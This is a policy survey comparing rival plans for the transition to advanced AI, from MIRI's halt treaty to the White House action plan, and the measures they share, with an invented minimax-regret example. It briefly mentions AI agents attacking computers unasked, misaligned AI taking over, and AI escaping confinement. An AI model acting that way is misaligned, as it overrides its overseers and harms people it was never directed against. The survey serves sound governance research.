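# Measures shared by rival plans for the transition to advanced AI

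## The plans and the assumptions that divide them

A transition plan is a published proposal for how a government, a developer or the world should handle the arrival of artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than people. Researchers, company heads and governments have written such plans, and they disagree about whether to halt development, slow it down, race to finish first or let the technology spread. People with opposite aims can still support the same measure, such as a chip registry, a database of who owns advanced AI chips and where the chips are. Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, recommends a registry because a deal between the United States and China could fall apart if either side suspected the other of hiding chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, focuses on keeping the United States secure and competitive,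 and recommends a similar record of where high-end chips go so that officials can catch smugglers.

### Basic terms

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that performs at human level across those tasks, and they expect AGI to come first.

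Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend. It is difficult partly because nobody writes a model's behaviour by hand. Automated training sets the model's weights, which are hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, and engineers cannot read a goal off these numbers or type one in. A thief would want the weights, because anyone who copies them has the model.

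Compute is the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run models. The usual unit for the size of a training run is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single step of arithmetic.

Automated AI R&D, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, is central to several of the plans. Scher and colleagues think that if models speed up the development of their successors, substantially superhuman AI could follow within months or a few years.

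### Halt plans

A halt plan would use an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence until people can build it safely. The Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, published a draft treaty for such a halt in November 2025. The team assumes that developers are not on track to solve alignment in time, and that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is far more risk than governments accept from any other technology. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition and decide by consensus in an Executive Council.

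The main instrument is a cap on training. The treaty in MIRI's *Summary* (2026) would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require inspectors' approval and monitoring for those above 10²². OpenAI used more than ten times the upper limit to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. Signatories would move every cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, into monitored facilities; 16 such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. The treaty would also restrict some research, because better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given capability roughly threefold each year, which would weaken the cap. As a last resort, members could use cyber or military force against a project to build superintelligence. Restrictions might last decades, and Scher and colleagues suggest lifting them once alignment research has a years-long record of solved problems and experts agree that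 its methods work.

*A Narrow Path*, published in October 2024 by the British campaign group ControlAI, is the oldest of the eight plans. It proposes preventing superintelligence for 20 years, building international institutions during that time, and only then developing powerful AI under human control. The first step would be national laws that require licences for large training runs and ban AI systems that improve other AI systems or that can break out of the environment their operators put them in.

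### Slowdown plans

A slowdown plan would let AI advance at a negotiated or managed pace, with verification. *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", is a year-by-year scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The group offers it as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040, but it would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not acted.

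Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, explains how the plan would work. The two governments jointly control the supply of new chips and track down existing ones, of which the authors think 98.5 per cent could be found. They move the chips into data centres that each side's auditors can inspect. Companies keep training and selling models, under a capability ceiling that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s the governments stop raising it at about the level of the most gifted humans, and set these systems to work on alignment in guarded data centres, where they are confined.

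The authors also explain why they would not wait much longer. Arms-control agreements decay. New START, for example, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, broke down in 2023 and expired in 2026. A secret project running on the missing 1.5 per cent of chips might reach dangerous AI in somewhat more than a decade. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so a dangerous training run might one day fit on a university's hardware, where no inspector would find it.

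Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, proposes a milder plan. In the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asks companies to improve their models more slowly, without stopping training, so that safety work can keep up. His reasons are that AI has begun to speed up its own development and that, in the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack. His first step is embedded evaluators, outside experts who have the same access as employees and check whether a company keeps its safety commitments. The second is for companies in democratic countries to coordinate on common standards and limits to the pace, with government help where competition law stands in the way. The third is coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify compliance. The New Indian Express's *Who gets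 to set AI's speed?* describes four levels for this last step, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons up to a full pause.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, published a report on pacing in August 2026. It aims to give the United States more time and more options before automated AI R&D gets out of control, mainly through 23 recommendations that the authors call low-regret, roughly meaning worth having even if the danger never comes. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a post on the economist Noah Smith's newsletter Noahpinion, sets out the areas they cover, including transparency and technology for verifying agreements between parties that distrust each other. The authors also want to extend the American lead over China, both to gain time and to strengthen Washington's position in negotiations.

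### Race and diffusion plans

A race plan puts national lead, dominance or deterrence first. Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025 with Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper compares superintelligence to nuclear weapons and argues that any state close to a monopoly on it would threaten the others, who could be expected to sabotage the project, first by cyberattack and perhaps later by striking data centres. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and proposes that states make it stable. It also proposes keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and strengthening America's economy and chip industry.

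The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025, under the motto "Winning the Race". The plan seeks American dominance in AI through lighter regulation, faster permits for data centres and power supply, exports of American AI technology to allies, and tighter controls on what reaches rivals. In Senate testimony in June 2026, Feith (2026) endorsed the aim of winning the race with China and argued that export controls preserve the American advantage.

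A diffusion plan treats AI as an ordinary general-purpose technology, like electricity, and favours wide adoption and resilience, meaning a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued for this approach in *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because firms and institutions change slowly even when laboratories move fast. They doubt that superintelligence is a useful concept for policy. They rely mainly on resilience and prefer it to restricting who may build powerful models, because they think restrictions would concentrate the technology in a few hands and leave society vulnerable if the restrictions failed.

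### Where the assumptions differ

Much of the difference between the plans comes from four judgements: how soon very powerful AI will come, how hard alignment is, what to expect of China, and how much power to trust a government with.

| Plan | Timelines | Difficulty of alignment | Cooperation with China | Trust in the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, draft treaty | Uncertain, possibly a few years | Very hard, perhaps decades of work | Co-leader of the treaty, under inspection | Wide powers over chips and research, despite some risk of abuse |
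| ControlAI, *A Narrow Path* | Close enough to need bans at once | Unsolved; 20 years without superintelligence | Partner in an international regime | National licensing and bans |
| AI Futures Project, *AI 2040* | 2030 if governments do nothing | Hard, but solvable with help from confined AI | Partner in a deal built to survive attempts to cheat | High: two governments set the pace |
| Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier* | Grave damage possible within 6 to 12 months | An extra year or two would help greatly | Limited, with chip controls kept | Legislation, plus outside evaluators |
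| Institute for Progress, pacing report | Automated AI R&D close enough to prepare for | Left open; more time has value | Extend the lead, keep a deal possible | Government action justified in each area |
| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, *Superintelligence Strategy* | Close enough for states to prepare now | Unsolved, with loss of control a threat to all states | Rival, restrained by mutual threat | High for security agencies |
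| White House, *America's AI Action Plan* | No forecast | A subject for research | Rival to outcompete | Low for regulation, high for promoting industry |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI as Normal Technology* | Decades, for effects on the economy | Less important than safeguards where people use AI | The plan does not depend on it | Low for powers to restrict AI, higher for ordinary regulators |

Plans that agree on most of these points can still disagree on one. MIRI's team (Scher and colleagues) and the AI Futures Project both fear that misaligned AI will take over, and both want a verified agreement between the United States and China. They differ over whether AI can help to solve alignment. The AI Futures Project's plan relies on that help in the 2030s, with the systems under heavy guard. MIRI's team calls such reliance an irresponsible gamble, because early AGI might be too weak for the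 job, and systems strong enough for it might be neither aligned nor controllable. MIRI's team therefore proposes a halt lasting decades, while the AI Futures Project proposes a slowdown of about ten years.

The last column of the table obscures a similar disagreement. Scher and colleagues concede that monitoring chips and researchers could help an authoritarian government. They accept this risk because they think the present course is worse, since a private company would probably build superintelligence and between one and ten people would control it. Narayanan and Kapoor also fear concentrated power, but they do not expect superintelligence soon, so they see the restrictions as the more likely cause.

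In *Five plans for navigating the intelligence explosion*, Parikh asks what would have to be true for each kind of plan to succeed. Dominance by one country needs either a large lead or AI that is easy to control, so that the leader has time to make its systems safe. A moratorium needs a clear trigger, some way to stop cheating as compute gets cheaper, and a way to end it. Building up society's defences works only if defence improves faster than attack and AI advances gradually enough for people to put them in place.

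### The A to D scheme and other ways of sorting

The AI Futures Project has its own scheme, which sorts plans mainly by how much control governments take. Marsh, a guest writer for the group, describes it as follows.

- **Plan A:** the United States and China agree to slow down and verify each other's compliance.
- **Plan B:** the American government is committed but has no strong agreement. It builds a lead of at least a year, sabotages projects that will not cooperate, and then spends the lead on automated alignment research.
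- **Plan C:** companies race with little government involvement, and a leading company that worries somewhat about alignment gathers compute in order to buy time for it later.
- **Plan D:** companies race, the leader is unconcerned, and a handful of its employees work on the risks.

Marsh estimates that the risk of a takeover, by AI or by people, is about half as great under Plan A as under Plan B, and he thinks it is even greater under Plans C and D. He also thinks that Plan C or D is the most likely to happen and Plan A the least likely.

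*AI 2040* sets out Plan A at length. Amodei's essay spans several plans, because embedded evaluators could work in a Plan C world while an agreement with Beijing belongs to Plan A. *America's AI Action Plan*, which places few restrictions on developers, is probably nearest to Plan D. A full shutdown, which Kokotajlo and his colleagues call Plan S, falls outside these four plans. *AI as Normal Technology* does too, since all four assume that somebody is about to build AGI. MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* instead divides the geopolitical response into four scenarios. In the one MIRI favours, states first build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to restrict dangerous AI, and later use it for a coordinated halt.

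### Plans that fit their family badly

The four families of halt, slowdown, race and diffusion are a convenience, and Amodei's position fits them least well. He wants to slow down, but *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express reports that he also backs restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and measures against the copying of American models. His company, Anthropic, has argued separately that democracies must lead in AI, and it credits export controls with defending the American lead in compute. A sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026), calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, and proposes a law with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds ever better AI without a brake. A reader could place him under slowdown for what he asks of companies and under race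 for what he asks of American policy towards China. The Institute for Progress is similarly hard to classify because its package combines the American lead with international diplomacy.

*AI 2040* is close to being a halt plan. Semafor reported it as a call for a temporary pause in frontier research, and its scenario includes a long stop in the mid-2030s. But *AI 2040* also forecasts enormous economic growth before and during that stop, and companies keep their models on sale throughout. MIRI's treaty would not begin with a halt. Under MIRI's staged plan, the two governments would first promise not to use AI against each other's critical infrastructure and start tracking chips at home. They would accept binding limits on training only after testing ways to verify them.

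Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang belong with the race plans because they put deterrence and national strength first. But they argue against an American crash programme to build superintelligence, which they think China would see as a threat and try to sabotage. If deterrence worked as they hope, it would slow everyone down. The White House plan also fits this group imperfectly, because it is not meant to deal with superintelligence and much of it concerns the adoption of AI by industry and government, which Narayanan and Kapoor would also welcome.

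## What the plans share, measured from their texts

Researchers have published several comparisons that look for agreement among people with different hopes and fears about AI. The comparisons differ in what they count as agreement, and none covers the eight plans described above. A later table compares those eight directly.

### Assumptions behind five American proposals

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published a study of five American proposals in November 2025. Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance at the Frontier*, chose proposals from five kinds of author:

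- OpenAI's 2023 account of its approach to risks from its most capable models
- "Zero Trust AI Governance", by the AI Now Institute and two other advocacy groups
- a 2023 paper on regulating the most advanced AI, by 24 scholars
- SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024
- a framework against extreme risks, by four US senators

(Mina Narayanan, the lead author, is not the Arvind Narayanan who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*.)

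The team asked why each proposal would govern AI, what it would govern, who would govern and how. From the answers they worked out each proposal's assumptions, the conditions that must hold for it to succeed. They counted an assumption as shared if at least two of the five proposals relied on it, and suggested a higher threshold for larger sets. A blank cell in their tables means that a proposal does not address the point, not that it rejects it.

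All five proposals relied on standards or frameworks for managing risk, on information passing between developers, users and government, and on companies disclosing how they develop AI. Four of the five also needed ways to enforce compliance and to monitor AI's effects. The proposals had fewer techniques in common. Preventing model theft, watermarking AI output, tracing harms back to AI and monitoring access to compute each had the support of two or three proposals, though not always the same ones. The only technique with wider support was identifying risks before they cause harm, which four proposals assumed would work.

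Some of this agreement comes from broad labels. The senators' framework would require developers to notify a federal body before training a frontier model. OpenAI's proposal calls for informing other laboratories of vulnerabilities and publishing system cards, documents that explain how an AI system works, but it does not specifically mention disclosure to government. Narayanan and colleagues count both plans' measures as company disclosure.

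A shared assumption is also weaker than a shared recommendation. Four of the five proposals assume that government already has the talent and capacity for technical work such as setting standards. Four assume that independent auditors exist and can do the job. The CSET team doubts both assumptions, citing an American shortage of scientific and technical workers and auditors who lack independence. If government cannot hire the people it needs, four of the proposals will run into the same problem. The sample is also narrow, since all five proposals are American and date from 2023 or 2024, and none proposes a halt or a national race.

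### Eleven points from two opposed camps

Another approach is to ask people with opposite expectations to write down what they agree on. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* is a joint essay published in Asterisk in November 2025. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote it with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, who had earlier co-written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research leads rapidly to superintelligence.

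The essay grew out of a two-day workshop that CSET hosted in July 2025. Larsen, Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini were among those who tried to find strongly held disagreements about the near term, and to their surprise they failed. Carlini wrote the first draft of the essay, and the others revised it until it represented their views. Its first five points are mostly forecasts. The other six concern policy:

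6. Alignment is unsolved and needs more research, but nobody should rely on it as the only defence. People should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and develop controls that work even if it is. Narayanan and Kapoor have more faith in such controls than the other three, who expect them to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.
7. Current AI systems should not have autonomous control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. The *AI 2027* authors might hand over some responsibilities later, after rigorous proof that the systems are safe.
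8. Developers should have to disclose their safety measures and explain why they think their systems are safe. Independent auditors should test models during and after training. Whistleblowers need stronger protection, and outside researchers need legal safe harbours.
9. Governments should build the expertise to follow the AI industry. They can help to evaluate models, especially where national security is involved, and coordinate defences that AI companies cannot put in place themselves.
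10. The spread of AI through the economy is generally good. It brings immediate benefits, teaches people about AI's weaknesses and lets defenders use AI against threats such as cyberattacks.
11. Rapid improvement of AI in secret would be dangerous, and governments should watch for it. News of capabilities, safety methods and incidents should reach the public quickly.

Points 8, 9 and 11 are all meant to get information about AI out of the companies. Neither weight security nor compute tracking is on the list. Both are also missing from *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* (Arnold and Toner, 2024), an earlier search for measures that would satisfy people who fear an AI catastrophe as well as people more concerned with present harms such as surveillance and poor working conditions. It proposed expertise in government, better measurement of AI systems, third-party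 audits, a public system for tracking incidents, disclosure requirements and clear rules on liability.

Both lists were meant to contain measures that each side could accept for its own reasons, and compute tracking is probably missing because only one side favours it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that monitoring data centres becomes less and less practical as training gets cheaper, and that maintaining the restrictions would take increasingly draconian measures. They do not object in the same way to securing model weights, but they worry about policies that assume weights will never be stolen or leaked, and they argue that society must be able to withstand the shock if that happens.

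### American and Chinese documents

Several plans depend on an agreement between Washington and Beijing, so it matters whether the two countries mean the same things by the same measures. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) examined 44 documents in their original languages, 30 Chinese and 14 American. The documents included laws, standards, company white papers and papers released with AI models. The researchers coded 430 passages by the risk or form of governance each dealt with, then graded the overlap on each topic as strong, moderate or weak.

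The American and Chinese documents overlapped more on risks than on forms of governance. Among the major risks, overlap was weak only on privacy. Among forms of governance, it was strong only on using AI for safety and on bringing interested parties together. It was moderate on model evaluations, adversarial testing, outside audits and licensing, and weak on information disclosure, risk assessments and liability. All five proposals in the CSET study relied on company disclosure, so agreement among Americans on disclosure is weak evidence of agreement with China.

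The moderate grade for evaluation hides large differences in what the two countries test for. Documents from both call for evaluating models before release and monitoring them afterwards. American developers call for tests of dangerous capabilities. Chinese companies knew of such tests, but one of them, Baichuan, included none in its technical papers. American officials wanted to know whether a model makes it easier to build a chemical or biological weapon than the internet alone does. The closest Chinese tests, run by a state-linked think tank, treated hazardous chemicals as forbidden content, in the same category as gambling and pornography, so a laboratory could pass one kind of test and fail the other.

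The study found more common ground on model weights. President Biden's 2023 executive order and voluntary commitments by American companies obliged developers to disclose how they protect weights from theft. A report by the Chinese company Tencent also described measures for protecting weights, and a Chinese standards body told companies to separate the computers used for training from those that serve users. So people in both countries want to stop theft, although companies in each country may fear theft by the other's government.

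Siddiqui and colleagues collected their documents in April 2024, before President Trump rescinded Biden's order, which supplied many of the American passages. They did not measure how often their coders agreed. Two authors graded each overlap separately and settled differences by discussion. The grades are therefore informed judgements about American policy under Biden, and some of the overlap may have ended with his order.

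### Eight plans against six measures

The table below compares the eight plans with six measures, each in a broad form:

- **Evaluation capacity:** governments, or bodies they set up or rely on, can test AI models.
- **Compute tracking:** an authority knows where advanced chips are or what people use them for.
- **Weight security:** developers or governments protect models from theft.
- **Alignment research:** people work on keeping AI systems under control and true to their developers' aims.
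- **Emergency preparedness:** governments and others prepare for harm or crises involving AI before they happen.
- **Transparency with whistleblower protection:** developers disclose safety information, and employees can safely report dangers.

A plan *endorses* a measure if it recommends the measure in roughly this form. It *endorses with conditions* if it supports only part of the measure, limits it to a narrower purpose or calls it inadequate. A plan *opposes* a measure if its authors argue against it, and is *silent* if they do not address it. A dash means the evidence does not settle which mark applies. Only the plan itself and its authors' descriptions of it count as evidence. For example, the CAIS Action Fund, which is linked to Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety, campaigns for a chip registry and whistleblower protections, but its agenda is a separate document and does not affect the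 marks for *Superintelligence Strategy*.

| Plan | Evaluation capacity | Compute tracking | Weight security | Alignment research | Emergency preparedness | Transparency, whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, draft treaty | With conditions | Endorses | With conditions | Endorses | With conditions | Endorses |
| ControlAI, *A Narrow Path* | – | With conditions | – | Endorses | – | – |
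| AI Futures Project, *AI 2040* | Endorses | Endorses | With conditions | Endorses | – | Endorses |
| Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier* | With conditions | – | – | Endorses | – | With conditions |
| Institute for Progress, pacing report | – | With conditions | – | – | – | With conditions |
| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, *Superintelligence Strategy* | – | Endorses | Endorses | – | With conditions | – |
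| White House, *America's AI Action Plan* | Endorses | With conditions | With conditions | With conditions | Endorses | Silent |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI as Normal Technology* | Endorses | Opposes | Silent | With conditions | Endorses | Endorses |

All four families of plan support evaluation capacity, though for different purposes. The White House plan has federal officials test models for risks to national security. In *AI 2040*, governments need to measure capabilities to enforce a ceiling on them. In MIRI's summary, the draft treaty lets an international technical body test new models to adjust the limits on training, and keeps the details of the results secret by default. Amodei's embedded evaluators would not be a government body, so his essay gets a conditional mark. Narayanan and Kapoor ask more generally for technical expertise in government.

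Compute tracking is the only measure that drew outright opposition, from Narayanan and Kapoor. The draft treaty, *AI 2040* and *Superintelligence Strategy* would all track where chips are. ControlAI's licences apply to large training runs, the White House plan explores location checks on chips to help enforce export rules, and the Institute for Progress, in its list on Noahpinion, supports technology for verifying agreements. The last three get conditional marks because each covers only part of the measure. Export controls alone do not count as tracking, since a ban on sales does not create a record of where chips are.

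Only *Superintelligence Strategy* endorses weight security without conditions, to keep dangerous models from terrorists. The White House plan calls in general terms for protecting American AI from hackers and disloyal insiders. The draft treaty sets security standards for the facilities that house large groups of chips. The guarded data centres in *AI 2040* would make theft harder, but they serve mainly to confine the AI systems inside, so that plan's mark could reasonably have been a dash.

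Supporters of alignment research mean somewhat different things by it. Scher and colleagues, ControlAI and Amodei all want a halt or a slowdown to gain time for it. The White House plan supports research on how to understand and control AI systems and make them robust. Narayanan and Kapoor want more money for research on risks, but would direct much of it to neglected questions such as how criminals and other attackers actually use AI.

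Support for emergency preparedness is similarly mixed. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend early-warning systems and defences against known risks, and the White House plan would prepare federal agencies to respond to AI incidents. *Superintelligence Strategy* focuses more on crises between states. It recommends that rivals tell each other in advance how they would escalate, and that companies build data centres far from cities. Scher and colleagues call greater resilience a noble aim but think it insufficient, because some attacks may be cheap to mount and hard to stop. In an emergency, their treaty would let the head of its technical body change key limits immediately, for up to thirty days, before the Executive Council had to approve.

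The draft treaty would require developers to be transparent with its own officials by reporting their code, data and planned computation for any training run large enough to need monitoring. It would also give whistleblowers confidential channels. Narayanan and Kapoor also support disclosure requirements and whistleblower protection, as does the AI Futures Project. Amodei and the Institute for Progress count as supporting transparency but not whistleblower protection. *America's AI Action Plan* has no whistleblower measure and requires no general safety disclosures from developers. Outside the eight plans, *Radical Optionality*, a set of proposals for governments that take the arrival of transformative AI seriously, also combines reporting requirements with whistleblower protections.

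### How the result depends on the counting

Of the 48 cells, 30 record support, 16 of them without conditions. One records opposition, two record silence and 15 remain open. If silence is treated as neutral, support accounts for 30 of the 31 cells in which a plan takes a position, or 97 per cent. If silence counts as disagreement, the share falls to 30 of 33, or 91 per cent. If the open cells also turned out to be silent, it would fall to 30 of 48, or 63 per cent. Weight security and emergency preparedness would then each have the support of only four of the eight plans, compared with six each for compute tracking and alignment research.

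Counting support by family gives a different result. All six measures have some support in at least three of the four families, which is enough to call them shared. The treatment of silence doesn't affect this result, because the test counts only support. Without the conditional marks, however, only evaluation capacity, compute tracking and transparency still have support in three families. Alignment research and emergency preparedness have support in two, and weight security has support in one.

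| Measure | Plans in support, of eight | Families in support | Families in support without conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation capacity | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Compute tracking | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Weight security | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Alignment research | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Emergency preparedness | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Transparency, whistleblowers | 5 | 3 | 3 |

Even these three measures have some of their support only because they are described broadly. If compute tracking meant sending inspectors to check what a data centre's chips are doing, the draft treaty and *AI 2040* would still qualify, but the White House plan's location checks and the record of chip shipments in *Superintelligence Strategy* would not. If evaluation capacity meant testers with the power to stop a model, the White House plan would not count, because it gives testers no such power, and neither would *AI as Normal Technology*, which objects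 to requiring licences for powerful models. If transparency meant telling the public, the draft treaty would not count, because its reports go to the treaty's own technical body.

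## The view that shared measures are sound under any assumption

The simplest explanation for the overlap is that the shared measures are good policy whichever forecast of AI turns out to be right. On this view, governments can learn to test models or guard them from theft without first settling when superintelligence will arrive or how dangerous it will be.

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, have taken this position twice. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, compared six archetypal strategies and ended with several "no-regret" steps as a foundation for a full strategy. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States neither to race for AGI nor to restrict progress towards it. They would give priority to measures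 that avoid strategic disaster, regardless of the course AGI takes. The Institute for Progress (IFP) and two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI have developed the position in more detail.

### Five criteria and 23 recommendations

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to build the capacity to pace automated AI R&D. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) examined the letter's claims for IFP in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* They found empirical support for the claim that companies are moving towards fully automating AI research, but less evidence on how much this would speed up AI or how dangerous it would be. Anthropic's own measurements suggested that its Mythos models had started a steeper trend in capabilities, but independent measurements by the research organisation Epoch AI showed no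 recent acceleration as of August 2026.

The authors conclude that the risks justify preparation, but not yet a slowdown. They would make any slowdown conditional on thresholds that officials would set in advance for dangerous kinds of automated research. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move staff and chips into safety work or into spreading existing AI more widely. They fear that without preparation, a frightened public would push politicians into cruder measures, such as a ban on new data centres.

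IFP set five criteria for measures worth taking now. Each measure should:

1. target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
2. slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up;
3. cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI R&D and its risks prove unlikely;
4. avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies and countries;
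5. avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse.

Only the criterion on costs and benefits matches the usual meaning of "low-regret". The others mainly limit the harm a measure could do by itself, for example by holding back useful AI or by giving a few companies too much power.

The 23 recommendations fall into seven areas:

| Area | Number | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 2 | Let government and the public see how far companies have automated their research |
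| State capacity | 3 | Give officials the means to understand and respond, including a larger Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models |
| Risk management | 1 | Write guidelines in advance for a rapid growth in capabilities |
| Verification | 6 | Develop technology that lets rivals check how the other side uses its chips |
| Resilience | 2 | Strengthen defences against cyberattacks and biological threats |
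| Competition with China | 7 | Extend the American lead through export controls, secure model weights, electricity and data centres |
| Diplomacy | 2 | Prepare for cooperation with China and other countries |

The list includes a chip registry, guidelines for protecting weights and legal protection for whistleblowers. Together with the larger CAISI and the investments in resilience, this means IFP fully supports five of the six measures in the comparison of eight plans, which is more support than its open and conditional marks there indicate. The sixth measure, alignment research, has no recommendation of its own. If IFP's support is counted in full, emergency preparedness has unconditional backing in three families of plan instead of two, and weight security in two instead of one.

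Most of the measures are preparations. Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 468* that they would give countries more options. Clark co-founded Anthropic and has publicly supported managing the pace of AI.

### Building capacity before writing rules

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI make a more general argument in *Radical Optionality*, an essay published in April 2026. They start from four assumptions:

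- AI could bring a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution within ten years.
- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what risks they will pose or how best to govern them.
- A technology with major military uses will inevitably come under some government oversight.
- Governments need years to build the institutions for that oversight.

They conclude from these that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and build their ability to regulate well later. Agencies have to recruit scarce experts, set up secure ways to test models and share information, and obtain flexible legal powers. If they begin only when the danger is unmistakable, the best time to act will probably have passed.

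Winter and Bullock offer this programme to people who disagree about almost everything else. They point out to those who would leave AI to the market that hardly anyone would leave nuclear weapons to it. If AI becomes as important to national security, they argue, the state will step in, and a state that knows little about AI is more likely to regulate harshly or incompetently. They tell supporters of a treaty against frontier AI or a moratorium on data centres that neither has a realistic chance of becoming law soon, and that supporters can keep campaigning for them and back greater capacity in the meantime.

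They also test the programme against two opposed visions. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicts that the American government will take over AI development in a crash effort like the Manhattan Project. The cryptocurrency pioneer Vitalik Buterin wants to avoid such centralisation by developing technologies that favour defence. If Aschenbrenner is right, a prepared government will run the project better. If Buterin's future is the right goal, a government with other good options is less likely to seize control in a panic.

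The cost falls mostly on taxpayers. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule the Biden administration proposed but never finalised would have had about five companies each send the Commerce Department one email every few months. They would accept a 95 per cent chance that the money for a given measure is wasted, because the remaining 5 per cent could affect the most important invention in history. If AI progress stalls, most of the new capacity will be redundant, and the public will have lost money but very little innovation.

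European experts also prioritised capacity in *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a Policy Delphi survey, which focuses on disagreement among experts. Their answers suggested that AI regulation will stay useful mainly if bodies such as the EU's AI Office can enforce and update it. Technology-neutral wording and regulatory sandboxes, which the EU emphasises, seemed to matter less. The study did not test whether agencies with more capacity make better decisions.

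Winter and Bullock take seriously the worry that a government with new regulatory tools will look for reasons to use them, and they rely partly on oversight by elected politicians to guard against it. They also leave wider emergency powers off their list, citing the American government's use of such powers to punish Anthropic over a contract dispute. They argue that a good testing agency makes citizens safer without making the government much more dangerous to them.

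Winter and Bullock have a harder time answering supporters of a halt. *Radical Optionality* treats premature regulation as the mistake that is difficult to undo. But nobody could reverse a superintelligence's escape from control, which is the outcome that Scher and colleagues want their treaty to prevent. Someone who shares that fear could argue that a halt is what keeps options open. Winter and Bullock respond that authoritarian states would continue the research if democracies restricted it, and that powerful AI might itself prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. Both replies may be correct, but they rest on forecasts about other countries and about whether people can control powerful AI, and the plans disagree on those forecasts.

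### Dominance, regret and robust decision making

Decision theory has several ways to make "sound under any assumption" precise, the strictest of which is dominance. One option dominates another if it does at least as well in every possible future and better in at least one. If adding weight security to a plan dominated leaving it out, the decision would not depend on forecasts. Few policies pass this test, because almost all of them take money or effort, and there is usually some future in which neither was needed.

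A weaker standard uses regret, the difference between what a choice yields in a given future and what the best choice for that future would have yielded. If u(a, s) is the payoff of option a in future s, its regret is

r(a, s) = max over all options b of u(b, s) − u(a, s).

The minimax regret rule picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. It needs no probabilities, which is useful when people cannot agree on any. Another rule, max-min, picks the option with the best worst-case payoff. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a paper on models that combine climate and economy, describes max-min decisions as often too conservative.

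Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, recommends a broader method for AI called robust decision making. Analysts test candidate strategies against hundreds of plausible futures and look for the conditions under which each one fails. The usual alternative is to agree on a forecast and then act on it. According to Mengesha, that leads to gridlock when people cannot agree on the assumptions, and to overconfidence when they agree but the future turns out differently.

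### An invented example

Suppose a government must choose between a halt, a race, a diffusion plan and the package of shared measures. The numbers below are invented. Higher payoffs are better, and regret is shown in brackets.

| Choice | Alignment very hard | Tractable alignment, hard race | Slow diffusion | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | 10 (0) | −6 (14) | −8 (16) | 16 |
| Race | −10 (20) | 8 (0) | −2 (10) | 20 |
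| Diffusion | −8 (18) | 0 (8) | 8 (0) | 18 |
| Shared package | 3 (7) | 3 (5) | 2 (6) | 7 |

If alignment is very hard, for instance, a halt yields 10 and a race yields −10, so the regret of racing is 20. The shared package has the lowest maximum regret, 7, although it is not the best choice in any of the three futures. Each of the other plans beats it in at least one future, so it does not dominate any of them.

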